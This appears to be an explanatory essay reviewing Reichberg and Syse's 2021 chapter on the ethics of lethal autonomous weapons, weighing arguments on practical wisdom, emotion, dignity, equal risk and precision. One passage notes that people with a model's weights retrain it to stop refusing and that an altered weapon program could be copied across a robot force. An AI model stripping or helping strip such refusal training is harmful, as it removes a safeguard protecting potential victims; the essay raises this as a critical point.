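# "Applying AI on the Battlefield: The Ethical Debates" by Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse (2021)

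## What is this chapter, and what does it set out to do?

*Applying AI on the Battlefield* (2021), by Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse, is a thirteen-page book chapter on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human decision once someone has switched them on. The two philosophers spend most of the chapter surveying the moral arguments for and against such weapons. In the last few pages, they discuss how working alongside artificial intelligence affects soldiers' character and judgement.

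### Authors and origin

Gregory Reichberg and Henrik Syse are research professors at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Both work in the just war tradition, the line of thought from Augustine and Thomas Aquinas to Hugo Grotius about when going to war can be right and what soldiers may do during it. Reichberg wrote *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace* (2017), and Syse became chief co-editor of the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2009. According to PRIO, Reichberg has belonged to the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences since 2016, and Syse sat on the Norwegian Nobel Committee from 2015 to 2020.

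Syse told Bakkevig (2020), in *Non-Pacifist Philosophy in Good Faith*, about working at PRIO on the ethics of war from a non-pacifist point of view. He also recalled a military-ethics seminar that he and Reichberg ran there, which came to include the Norwegian Military Academy. That background shapes the chapter, in which Reichberg and Syse take for granted that some killing in war can be justified. They do not discuss the pacifist objection, which would apply to a LAWS on the same grounds as to a rifle.

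The chapter grew out of a conference that the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences held on 16–17 May 2019 at Casina Pio IV in Vatican City. "The changing character of warfare" was one of many topics on the programme, which also included medicine, farming and employment, as Gomes (2019) reported in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*. Some speakers argued for rules, including Angela Kane of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), who called for regulation that would cover lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to VCDNP's *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2019).

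Springer published the resulting volume in February 2021 as *Robotics, AI, and Humanity*, edited by von Braun, Archer and colleagues (2021). Reichberg is one of its four editors, who take their own position on autonomous weapons in their joint introduction. The chapter is number 12, on pages 147 to 159, and is the second of three in a part on armed conflict. It follows a chapter by Bruce Swett, Erin Hahn and Ashley Llorens on the state of battlefield robotics and precedes one by Nobumasa Akiyama on AI and nuclear deterrence. The chapter considers technology as it stood in 2019. Its web references were retrieved on 25 February 2020, so the text was probably close to finished a year before it was published.

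### Scope and starting assumption

Reichberg and Syse want to outline a debate rather than settle it. They leave out law because, they say, legal reasoning starts from different principles and uses different methods, so they cover the campaign for a treaty against "killer robots" in a sentence and a footnote. They also leave out most military uses of AI other than weapons, such as monitoring troop movements, evacuating the wounded and disposing of explosives.

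Decision-support systems are an important kind of software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Reichberg and Syse count them as AI applied to weaponry and mention them at the start, but nearly all the arguments they then survey concern machines that attack without human approval. They return to decision-support systems only at the end.

The chapter has three parts. The first gives background on why armed forces want these weapons, what "autonomous" means, and how engineers might build ethical rules into a machine. The second covers the ethical arguments, which it groups into principled and pragmatic. A principled argument would hold however well the technology worked, while a pragmatic argument depends on how the technology performs and what its use leads to. Reichberg and Syse admit that this distinction is not sharp. The third part discusses the "force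 mix", military jargon for the combination of humans and machines in one fighting force, and ends with a list of research questions.

Reichberg and Syse start from the assumption that AI is a tool, and much of their argument depends on it. AI imitates human abilities such as sensation, memory and inference, sometimes falling short of people and sometimes surpassing them, but it lacks agency in the proper sense, which in their view requires self-awareness and the ability to set goals. They accept that a machine can run in "autonomous mode", making decisions and learning from earlier ones, but hold that it still serves in a support capacity and that responsibility for any wrongdoing lies with the people who proposed, designed, operated or directed its use.

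The assumption that a machine cannot be responsible keeps questions about robot persons out of the chapter (other contributors to the volume take those up), and it prevents commanders from blaming the machine. But it doesn't support everything Reichberg and Syse conclude from it. If the machine isn't responsible, then either some human is or nobody is, and they give no argument against the second possibility. Suppose a weapon learns to treat a certain kind of lorry as hostile. Its designers tested it with reasonable care, the commander used it as instructed, and it destroys a lorry full of refugees. We can easily trace the causes back to human beings, but it may be hard to find one who deserves the blame.

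### Why armed forces want autonomy

The military case for AI starts from the remotely piloted drone, familiar from Afghanistan, whose pilot may sit thousands of kilometres away. Reichberg and Syse list three drawbacks: each vehicle needs one or more operators; it depends on a communication link, which an enemy can disrupt and which doesn't work in some places, such as deep under water; and it is slow, because every action has to wait for a human to react. A vehicle directed by AI avoids all three. Speed matters especially for swarms, in which many vehicles attack one target or another swarm in tight coordination, for cyber attacks that take milliseconds, and for defence against incoming missiles.

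Reichberg and Syse add a fourth reason, the protection of one's own troops, which they say has been a paramount concern for conventional armies since the First World War. The United States learned in Vietnam how much political damage casualties can do. This reason supports autonomy less than the others do, because an uncrewed drone already protects a pilot who controls it from another continent. Autonomy protects more soldiers only where remote control is impossible or needs people close to the fighting. The objection that LAWS make war riskless for one side therefore also applies to ordinary drones.

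### Degrees of autonomy

On the chapter's definition, a system is autonomous if it selects for itself the means to a goal that people have set. A cruise missile that follows a program does not qualify, however complicated the program. Since autonomy comes in degrees, Reichberg and Syse borrow a scale from the defence analyst Paul Scharre:

| Degree | How the weapon works | Their example |
|---|---|---|
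| Automatic | A simple threshold sets it off | Improvised explosive device |
| Automated | It follows complex rules | Precision-guided munition |
| Autonomous | It pursues a goal and selects the means | Harpy |

Harpy is an Israeli-made weapon that destroys radar installations within a given radius. Its users choose the type of target and the area, but nobody selects the individual radar in advance. Reichberg and Syse explain autonomy in terms of machine learning, which is a little misleading here, because Harpy predates the current wave of machine learning and does not need it. It is at the top of the scale because of how much its users leave undecided when they launch it.

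Reichberg and Syse also observe that the label "autonomous" depends partly on the observer. People call a machine autonomous when they cannot follow its workings, but tend to call it automated once they understand its logic. They think free will in the full sense, where no single reason compels an action, is almost certainly beyond any machine.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) sets out an earlier version of this scheme, with a caution that the chapter does not repeat. People use "autonomy" for at least three different things: how complex a machine is, how much control a human has over it, and which task it performs without a human. These vary independently. A landmine is a simple machine, yet once it is active no human controls whom it kills. Scharre and Horowitz therefore consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the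 task. Reichberg and Syse treat complexity and human control separately, but they say little about the task, and a reader could easily conclude that more complex weapons are necessarily under less human control.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control in terms of a "loop". A human is in the loop if they must approve each attack, on the loop if they can veto it, and out of the loop if they only activate the weapon.

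Take a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The US Navy has had one for decades, the Close-In Weapon System, and Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the Office of Naval Research, noted that it ran fully automatically only as a last line of defence. Imagine a gun of this sort with a switch for all three settings:

- In the loop, the radar picks up an object closing on the ship, the software classifies it as a missile and aims the gun, and then everything stops until an officer gives the order to fire.
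- On the loop, the same steps lead straight to firing unless the officer intervenes.
- Out of the loop, the crew turns the gun on, and from then on it fires at whatever meets its criteria, without reporting back.

Reichberg and Syse point out that the terms describe modes of operation, and that one machine may have all of them. The hardware is the same in each mode, so an inspector who examined the gun in port could not tell how its crew would use it at sea.

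The officer can also have very little time to use the veto. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar at six kilometres arrives in twenty seconds. An officer who has to notice the alert, question it, check it and press a button in that time is on the loop in a rather formal sense. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz already counted at least thirty countries with human-supervised autonomous defences, built for attacks that leave a person too little time to respond. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials often say it does.

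### Building morality into a machine

If nobody approves individual attacks, any moral restraint has to be built into the machine beforehand. Reichberg and Syse rely heavily on Lin and colleagues to explain how that might work. Lin and colleagues in turn credit Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* (2008).

A robot has operational morality when its designers have foreseen every situation it will meet and programmed the right response to each, so the robot itself evaluates nothing. Functional morality is a built-in capacity to weigh moral and legal considerations in situations the designers did not foresee. Reichberg and Syse argue that operational morality is not enough because real environments are too complex for designers to anticipate every situation, people use machines in ways nobody planned, and the technology can be so complicated that its engineers cannot predict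 how it will respond to new inputs. They conclude that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) must have functional morality because battlefields are notoriously disorderly.

Lin and colleagues, the chapter's source, were more relaxed about this. They expected the first such robots to do narrow jobs, such as patrolling a border or fighting in a tightly limited area, and thought that programming in the relevant rules would be enough at first. The ship's gun suggests they had a point, since a short list of rules may cover nearly everything when the targets are objects moving at missile speed over open water. A short list would not be enough for a robot that searches houses, so the chapter's "must" holds for that robot but probably not for the gun.

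Functional morality also makes responsibility harder to assign. Reichberg and Syse praise operational morality because the designers and users have chosen every response, which leaves the lines of control, and hence of responsibility, "crystal clear". Functional morality is meant for cases in which they have not chosen the response. The chapter's opening claim about responsibility is therefore hardest to apply to the weapons that, by its own account, need functional morality.

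Engineers might build moral reasoning into a machine in two ways. The top-down way is to encode a moral theory in software as rules an algorithm can apply. The theory is usually some form of deontology (ethics as duties and rules) or consequentialism (ethics as producing the best outcomes). But rules can conflict. Suppose a robot has orders never to fire on a hospital and always to defend its convoy, and a sniper shoots at the convoy from a hospital roof. If both rules are absolute, the robot cannot act. If they are only guidelines, it may do something that nobody should have allowed.

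Even a consistent set of rules does not apply itself. The frame problem is the difficulty of getting a machine to pick out which features of a situation matter, so that it applies the right rule. Reichberg and Syse take an example from Lin and colleagues, who use Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A medic bends over a wounded fighter with a knife. The law is perfectly clear, and it is no help until something in the machine has settled whether this is surgery or murder. If the software gets that wrong, the clause about inaction tells the robot to stop the medic. (No weapon could obey the First Law anyway. But a rule against shooting the wounded raises the same difficulty, since the robot first has to recognise a wounded man.)

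Their other example is real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whom they do not name, saw his screen flash "launch", the signal for an American nuclear attack. He suspected a fault and waited. The warning came again several times, then changed to "missile strike", and the system reported its highest level of confidence. With seconds left, he telephoned the operators of the ground-based radars, who had seen nothing. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as missiles.

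The Petrov case only partly illustrates the frame problem. The system misread its sensor data, and a programmer could guard against that with a rule requiring radar confirmation before anyone acts. The moment before the telephone call is a better fit. The system showed its highest confidence level, and nothing on the screen suggested that Petrov should question its reliability, but he did. The early-warning system was also a decision-support system, and it did no harm because Petrov did not believe its warning.

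The bottom-up approach does without an explicit theory. Lin and colleagues describe a machine that tries out courses of action and receives a reward when its behaviour is morally praiseworthy, much as a child learns what is right before being able to say why. Reichberg and Syse connect this with virtue ethics, which starts from good character traits rather than from rules or consequences. They suggest that a neural network might acquire the right tendencies by practice, as a recruit does. In a hybrid version, an explicit account of the virtues would be added to evaluate what the trained machine does and supply reasons for it. In early 2020 they thought all this "still well off in the future", if it was feasible at all. They do not mention that somebody has to decide which behaviour earns the reward, or that a weapon learning by trial and error has to make its errors in simulation. The tendencies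 it learns there may not carry over to a real battlefield, which is much the same worry about unforeseen situations that led Reichberg and Syse to ask for functional morality.

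## Is it wrong in principle to let a machine decide to kill?

Reichberg and Syse open their ethical survey with the best-known argument for LAWS, which is that a machine feels no fear or rage and so would follow the laws of war more reliably than a soldier. They then set out four objections in principle: machines lack the practical wisdom that battle demands, they lack the emotions that good judgement needs, killing by machine violates human dignity, and a side that fights with machines takes no risk and so loses its right to kill.

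### Arkin's case for machines

The argument in favour comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He assumes that wars will continue and that armies will fight them with autonomous robots, and he asks whether the robots could follow the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. He gives six reasons to think they eventually could. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It may one day have much better sensors than a human. Designers can leave out fear and anger. Designers can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot can combine information from more sources than a human can in the time available. And a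 robot serving alongside soldiers could report any crimes they commit, which might deter them from committing any.

Most of Arkin's evidence is about how people behave in war. He relies heavily on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's Office, whose researchers had surveyed American soldiers and marines serving in Iraq:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
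| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite ethics training | 28% | 31% |

About a tenth said they had mistreated noncombatants, defined as unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

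Arkin's argument depends on the link with anger, but that link is only a correlation, and he had no robot to compare with the soldiers. He calls his laboratory's work very preliminary and lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the unsolved problems. He expects robots to behave better than human soldiers, but not perfectly. Reichberg and Syse present a stronger version of the argument, in which properly programmed machines would conform strictly to the law.

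Anger is also only one of the causes of atrocity that Arkin lists, along with unclear orders, pressure to produce a high body count, and the belief that killing civilians will help to win the war. He replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That is true, but a robot can still carry out a plan based on it.

One of his figures even supports the opposite view. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of the American infantrymen he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy during an engagement. Historians have since doubted Marshall's methods, but if he was even roughly right, something in those men held them back from killing, and a robot would not have it.

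### The objection from practical wisdom

Phronesis is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to judge rightly in a particular case, which needs good desires as well as knowledge. The objection runs as follows:

1. Nobody can work out beforehand what the right action on a battlefield will be, because too much depends on circumstances, including what the enemy freely chooses to do.
2. Where knowledge runs out, people choose rightly only if a well-ordered will directs their attention to what matters morally.
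3. No machine will ever have a will.
4. Therefore no LAWS can have phronesis, and none is a trustworthy substitute for a human combatant.

Suppose a soldier sees a figure running out of a house. He knows that he must never intentionally harm noncombatants, but knowing this general rule isn't enough to make him look at the figure's hands. Reichberg and Syse follow Thomas Aquinas, who held that we know things in general terms but desire particular things. On this view, the soldier's will moves him to look, because he does not want to harm *this person*.

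Reichberg and Syse admit in a footnote that the claim about machines and the will is "not self-evident", but they don't give the argument for it. The whole objection depends on that claim, and the paper gives readers who doubt it no reason to change their minds.

A critic could also grant that machines have no will and ask why they need one. In this argument, the will is needed to direct attention, but a neural network can learn from examples which features of a scene matter without anyone writing a rule. Reichberg and Syse present machine learning as the latest attempt to reduce virtue to knowledge, a project they trace back to Socrates. But when they discuss how engineers might build a moral machine, they compare training a network to the way people acquire good habits, which is much closer to Aristotle's view of virtue.

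Even if a machine lacks phronesis, it may not be a worse combatant than the soldiers it would replace. Most armies include many frightened nineteen-year-olds, and Aristotle would not have credited them with practical wisdom. The Iraq survey suggests that many trained adults lack it too. So the objection shows at most that a machine falls short of an ideal soldier. Showing that it is worse than actual soldiers would require comparing their decisions.

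Renic and Schwarz (2023) reply in *Crimes of Dispassion* that human soldiers constantly fall short of the standard, but LAWS lack the capacity to meet it. That difference matters for training, since an army can teach a recruit to judge better only if he is able to judge at all. It matters less to the person running out of the house, who gains nothing from a capacity that the soldier fails to use.

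Another possible reply is that the weapon itself need not have the wisdom. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), argues that machines can malfunction or make mistakes but cannot commit war crimes, and that morality belongs to the system as a whole, including its people. This reply works well for Harpy, the radar-destroying weapon, because a prudent commander can judge before launch whether anyone is likely to be near the radars. But if a robot is searching houses, the reply works badly, because the commander can't see the sort of detail Aristotle's point was about, such as the figure in the doorway.

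### The objection from emotion

Arkin's argument goes back to the Stoics, who thought that emotion always leads people astray. Its opponents hold that judgement is poorer without emotion. Mercy, for example, can lead a soldier to disobey a wrongful order or to spare an enemy whose death would achieve nothing. A machine without emotions would feel no mercy, so it would never make an exception. If someone reprogrammed it to commit atrocities, it would have no emotions to hold it back.

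Reichberg and Syse cite Adam Makos's book about the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler. In December 1943 Stigler came upon a crippled American bomber and escorted it towards safety instead of shooting it down. The bomber was a lawful target, so a robot that met Arkin's standard perfectly would have been free to destroy it, and probably would have. This example supports the objection better than disobedience to criminal orders does, because a machine that follows the law should refuse those orders anyway.

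But the same capacity for feeling produces both Stigler and the angry men in the Iraq survey, and nobody knows whether it does more good than harm. The survey counted mistreatment but not the times a soldier felt pity and lowered his rifle. Arkin himself does not want to exclude every emotion. He expected some "affective processing" to help robots adapt after a violation, and his laboratory had already published work on modelling moral emotions.

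The claim that a machine could not refuse is now out of date. Reichberg and Syse take it from the roboticist Aaron Johnson and the philosopher Sidney Axinn, who in 2013 found it hard to see how a machine could override its software. Developers train large language models, the software behind chatbots, to decline harmful requests, and a commercial chatbot in 2026 will normally refuse to help plan a massacre. Its training made refusal part of how the software works, so it can refuse without overriding that software or needing to feel anything.

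Reprogramming is still a worry, however. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can train it to stop refusing, and hobbyists routinely do this with freely available models. Governments and armed groups can indoctrinate soldiers too, but they have to indoctrinate each one, and some will resist. An attacker who altered the software of a robot force could copy the change to every machine in it. Training machines to refuse therefore gives some protection against a bad order but very little against an enemy or a government that controls the training.

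Renic and Schwarz object to Arkin's argument on different grounds. They think his picture of human misconduct is accurate but too narrow, because many of the worst killings in history were dispassionate. Their examples include the Nazi camps, where guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles, and the American war in Vietnam, where commanders measured success by body count. The pressure to raise the count encouraged soldiers to treat anyone in a conical hat as a potential enemy. Renic and Schwarz argue that sorting people into categories and killing by category weakens moral restraint, and that LAWS work this way by design, though they do not equate LAWS with genocide.

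All their historical cases involve people killing people, so they cannot show that machines would do worse. But the cases do weaken the assumption that removing passion from war would also remove atrocities. The dispute continued in 2025, when Schwarz and Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who had criticised how opponents of autonomous weapons use the idea of "the human".

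Reichberg and Syse do not answer the objections from practical wisdom and emotion, though they answer the other two at length. Their abstract lists emotion, dignity and equal risk among the objections but omits practical wisdom, the one closest to Reichberg's own work on Aquinas. It is also doubtful that either unanswered objection is principled in the chapter's sense, meaning that it would hold however well the technology worked. Both are complaints that a machine will choose badly, and it is hard to see what would be left of them if a machine reliably chose as a wise and merciful soldier would.

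### The objection from dignity

Johnson and Axinn compare a LAWS to a mousetrap. It is acceptable to catch a mouse in a trap, but a human being must have more dignified treatment, so no machine should kill one. Reichberg and Syse add the image of an animal slaughtered on a conveyor belt, and they supply a theory to support the intuition:

1. Killing in war is compatible with the dignity of the person killed only if it remains a relation between persons.
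2. A machine is not a person, so it cannot take part in such a relation.
3. Therefore it is wrong for a LAWS to kill a combatant, even one whom a human soldier could rightly have killed in the same situation.

The idea of a relation between persons comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that hostility, properly conducted, is directed at someone as a subject. If I shoot at you because you are trying to kill me, you can understand my reason, so even as I kill you I treat you as a person and not as an obstacle.

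One reply is that this describes chivalry, and that modern armies often regard their enemies as terrorists or criminals. This reply is weak, because armies can have a duty to respect their enemies even if they often fail to do so.

A harder point to answer is that the objection condemns too much. High-altitude bombing, roadside bombs and booby traps are all impersonal, and Reichberg and Syse note that hardly anyone wants to ban them on that ground. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, also finds that other weapons compromise dignity. A defender could reply that a bomber crew at least decides to attack these people at this moment, but nobody makes that decision with a booby trap, which kills whoever opens the door. Someone who accepts the dignity objection should probably conclude that booby traps are wrong as well, and some people will readily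 accept that.

The objection is also weaker if AI is a tool, as the chapter assumes. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, defends a version of it but concedes that the strongest form works only if the robot itself does the killing. If a commander kills by means of the weapon, there is still a relation between two people, though a distant one, and the wrong depends on conventions about what is disrespectful. Reichberg and Syse don't notice that their assumption leaves only this weaker form. It is also hard to say which human capacity machines lack that would make killing by them wrong. Lim (2019) argues that it cannot be the capacity for emotion.

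Johnson and Axinn make an exception for defensive machines. They would allow an air-defence system, or a turret that fires on anyone who enters a marked perimeter, provided its owners have announced the zone well in advance. Reichberg and Syse reply that this exception undermines the whole objection. If warning makes the killing permissible, then a public war gives enough warning, because combatants know that they are legitimate targets once they step onto the battlefield.

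But a battlefield is not much like a marked perimeter. People can see a fence and keep out, whereas fighting moves and often reaches people in their homes. Inside an announced zone, a machine can treat a person's presence as evidence of hostility, but in a contested town it has to distinguish civilians from fighters. Reichberg and Syse can answer that they mean only combatants and are assuming a machine that can identify them. Even so, a conscript asleep in his barracks has not ignored a warning as a trespasser has. Posting a warning treats people as able to understand a reason and act on it, but the conscript may have had hardly any choice about being there.

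The comparison is weak, but the exception is still a problem for Johnson and Axinn. If a turret may kill a trespasser without violating his dignity, then killing by machine does not in itself violate dignity. The roaming robot must be wrong for another reason, perhaps because it gives its victims no fair chance to stay away. The campaign group Article 36 draws a different line in *War criminality* (2022), which supports banning autonomous weapons that target people directly, as opposed to military vehicles, and any that lack meaningful human control.

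Renic and Schwarz make a version of the argument that doesn't rely on chivalry. They think the affront lies in how targets are selected. The machine turns a person into a pattern of data, matches it to a category with some degree of confidence, and cannot weigh what does or doesn't make him liable to attack. This explains why two missiles with identical warheads might differ morally. But their own evidence suggests that autonomy isn't essential to the affront. They quote an American intelligence source who said that analysts in the drone programme, where people made the decisions, came to think of a target as a mere "selector" and stopped using his name.

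Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, quotes the chapter's conveyor-belt sentence and argues that dignity can sometimes require using LAWS. He imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only available company will probably attack civilians, but the officer also has advanced LAWS that distinguish civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may use the machines, and must use them if taking the position would prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians there. In a further case, the officer also has a well-behaved company, but the machines are still more accurate, and Kahn thinks the officer must still choose the machines.

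He grants, for the sake of argument, that sending a machine expresses contempt for enemy combatants. But he distinguishes basic dignity, which concerns our most fundamental abilities to live self-directed lives, from less urgent kinds, and holds that protecting basic dignity comes first. He thinks endangering civilians violates their basic dignity, whereas showing contempt for combatants doesn't violate theirs.

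Kahn's argument depends almost entirely on that ranking, which he admits to stating "rather dogmatically". Someone who shares Nagel's view would deny that the manner of killing a man is a lesser matter, separate from killing him. Kahn's cases also assume machines that, as he acknowledges, did not exist when he wrote. Still, it is hard to tell the civilians in his example that they must take their chances with the company so that the enemy's soldiers can have a dignified death. If so, dignity should be weighed against other considerations and does not support an absolute ban.

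### The objection from equal risk

The political theorist Michael Walzer is the source of the phrase "moral equality of combatants", the view that soldiers on both sides have the same rights and duties in battle, whichever side's cause is just. The law takes the same line. Lazar (2017) points out that the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions applies without distinction as to the causes for which the parties fight. This leaves a puzzle about why a soldier may kill an enemy who has done nothing wrong. The legal scholar Paul Kahn (2002), in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, finds the answer in self-defence, and the objection builds on it:

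1. Soldiers may kill morally innocent enemies only because each side exposes the other to danger.
2. A side that sends only machines exposes none of its soldiers.
3. Therefore that side has no right to kill, and its victory would be without honour.

Moral equality alone does not lead to this conclusion. A sniper and his target can have equal rights even though the target is usually in far more danger. The argument depends on Paul Kahn's claim about where the right to kill comes from, which is open to question because people may defend others as well as themselves. An invading army endangers a city's inhabitants even when the machines defending them have no crew.

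Paul Kahn's own conclusion is also more limited than the chapter's version of the objection, which is that nothing can justify a riskless war. He says war without reciprocal risk must become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the use of force. Police officers may not shoot a suspect merely because he belongs to a gang. Under similar rules, a LAWS could presumably stop a gunman who was about to fire but could not attack a sleeping platoon.

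Reichberg and Syse consider three replies. One is that robots will eventually fight only robots, so that neither side has an unfair advantage over human beings. They credit this idea to Arkin, although his 2010 article does not state this goal and describes mixed teams of soldiers and machines. They rightly doubt that it would work. Unless both governments agree beforehand that the loser of the robot battle will surrender, the losing side will send people to fight the winner's machines.

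Another reply is to reject the moral equality of combatants. If only soldiers with a just cause have the right to kill, their side has no duty to share the risk with its enemies. Reichberg and Syse say that on this view "no sound moral argument" would remain against LAWS that attack only combatants. That goes too far, because the dignity objection and the doubts about a machine's judgement do not depend on whose cause is just. Moreover, nearly every government believes its own cause is just.

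The philosopher James Cook still accepts the moral equality of combatants and warns against romanticising risk and death. He thinks armies should use technology if it can protect their own troops and improve accuracy. This is a sensible reply to anyone who thinks danger ennobles war, and some of the chapter's language about honour invites that reply. But it doesn't quite answer Paul Kahn's claim that the permission to kill depends on danger, because one can accept that claim without admiring danger.

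Whichever reply is best, autonomy has little to do with the matter. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether autonomous weapons raise different moral concerns from human-guided long-distance weapons. On this point the concerns seem to be the same, since a drone pilot is already out of the enemy's reach.

Riskless war does not require drones. Jeff McMahan describes how NATO fought in Kosovo in 1999 without losing anyone to combat, by keeping its crewed aircraft above the range of Serbian anti-aircraft fire, which made its strikes somewhat less accurate. In *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, Simpson (2015) raises the same problem about technologically enhanced soldiers who face an enemy too weak to threaten them. According to the summary in *Ethics, Technology & War*, Walzer worries that the absence of risk tempts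 states to use drones more often and to relax the rules.

Anyone who accepts the objection should therefore also reject much of modern air power. The objection would not apply to some LAWS, such as a fully autonomous robot that clears a building alongside an infantry squad, because the soldiers are still within range of enemy rifles.

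## Would such weapons make war less deadly?

Someone who finds nothing wrong in principle with LAWS may still oppose them because of their practical effects. Reichberg and Syse divide the debate between "optimists", who expect more precise attacks and fewer deaths, and "pessimists", and they leave the dispute open. In their view, the optimists' case depends on machines that can reliably tell whom to attack, while much of the pessimists' case is that nobody will be able to trust such machines any time soon. Not all pessimist arguments rely on that doubt, and the worry that LAWS would make wars easier to start gets stronger the better the weapons work.

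### What the optimists expect

Besides Arkin's point that machines feel no rage, the optimists argue that an army can risk losing a machine more readily than a soldier. A robot can move close to its target before firing, a risk soldiers often avoid, and so aim better and spare the people and buildings nearby. It could also carry several weapons and pick the right one, wounding a man in the foot where a frightened soldier would fire at his chest. Reichberg and Syse report a similar hope that decision-support systems will tell soldiers more about their surroundings and so let them disable an enemy without killing him more often.

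The engineer John Canning went further and proposed a "dream machine" that would target weapons and not the people holding them. A civilian who keeps a gun for protection would then lose only the gun. Lin and colleagues thought the idea worth pursuing but reported the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's objection that a patrol robot might not be able to tell a gun from a child's ice-cream cone. The hope of disabling enemies instead of killing them has another weakness, because a machine accurate enough to hit a foot can also be ordered to aim at the head.

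The optimists also mention lower cost and greater speed. These are good reasons for an army to want autonomous weapons, but neither saves lives by itself, and lower costs may lead an army to attack more often.

### Strawser's duty

Reichberg and Syse credit the philosopher Bradley Strawser with the optimists' boldest conclusion, that using and developing "increasingly autonomous" weapons may be a duty if they are likely to reduce casualties significantly. Strawser's 2010 article seems to have been more cautious, judging by the passages Erich Riesen quotes in his Blog of the APA post defending the development of autonomous weapons. Under Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to lethal danger without need, so it must replace crewed aircraft with remotely piloted ones wherever it can do so without a significant loss of capability.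 He considers whether the same principle would require autonomous weapons, but concludes that the principled objections to them are strong enough to override it.

Riesen thinks Strawser should have taken his argument further. Soldiers also risk trauma and guilt, and with LAWS fewer people would have to make life-and-death decisions. When a LAWS kills a civilian by mistake, designers, testers and regulators would share the blame that now falls on one young soldier. Riesen considers this an improvement even if the total blame is the same, just as it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred. His argument requires only that the machine obey the laws of war as well as the average drone crew does.

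So it could succeed without saving any civilians. Spreading the blame also has a drawback. Riesen replies, correctly, that the machine will behave the same however many people share responsibility for it, but the people who decide how much testing is enough may act differently when they share that responsibility.

### Easier wars

The pessimists' best-known argument is that political leaders who expect to lose few of their own soldiers will go to war more readily. Reichberg and Syse cite the philosopher Peter Asaro for it, but they probably cite the wrong paper. Their reference is to *Robots and responsibility from a legal perspective* (2007), whose subject is who should answer for what a robot does. Lin and colleagues cite Asaro's 2007 work on responsibility and his 2008 work on lower barriers to war. The later paper is *How Just Could a Robot War Be?*

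Lin and colleagues also reply that if it is wrong to make war easier to choose, then it is wrong to improve battlefield medicine or body armour, and perhaps armies should fight with primitive weapons to keep war as terrible as possible. Riesen similarly points out that the objection applies to every technology that makes fighting safer, and that the extent to which safer wars lead to more wars is an empirical question.

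These replies rebut the claim that lowering the barrier to war is enough to condemn a weapon, but they don't show that LAWS would reduce deaths. Field hospitals may make governments slightly more willing to fight, but they also save many of the wounded, so they probably do more good than harm. Whether the same is true of LAWS depends on how many lives they would save in each war and how many wars they would add, and nobody knows either number.

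AI could also encourage war by making leaders too sure of winning. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers software that advises governments on whether to use force. He concedes that people judge this badly without software. Many Russian and Western experts, for example, expected Ukraine to collapse quickly in 2022. But he thinks AI would direct attention to what can be counted, such as tanks and money, and away from will, luck and what victory is supposed to achieve. In his best example, NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, a good prediction system would have correctly forecast a swift military victory, but the country fell apart anyway. Renic argues from history and has no case of a government that AI misled into war, so his argument supports caution but doesn't show that this happens.

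### Why precision doesn't settle the question

In an invented example, an air force carries out 100 strikes that kill five civilians each, 500 in all. New software reduces the deaths per strike by 40%, to three. Because strikes are now cheaper and seem more acceptable, the air force carries out 200, and 600 civilians die, 20% more than before. In general, if deaths per strike fall by a fraction *r*, total deaths fall only if the number of strikes grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *r*). Here that factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so the break-even point is roughly 167 strikes.

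The extra strikes might also replace deadlier attacks. If the second hundred strikes replaced an artillery bombardment that would have killed 300 people, the death toll would have fallen from 800 to 600. An optimist who measures accuracy and a pessimist who counts attacks can therefore both have correct figures without knowing whether the war has become less deadly.

### Mass attacks and the arms race

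The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls autonomous weapons "scalable weapons of mass destruction". A government that wants to kill a hundred thousand people with rifles needs many people willing to fire them, but with LAWS it needs only money, a factory and a few people to launch them. Reichberg and Syse report the fear that swarms could kill as many people as a nuclear explosion, and that once one side's robots are defeated, its civilians will be exposed to the winner's.

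Russell's point holds even if the software works well, because a swarm that could perfectly distinguish civilians from combatants would be just as useful to someone who wanted to kill civilians as to someone who wanted to spare them.

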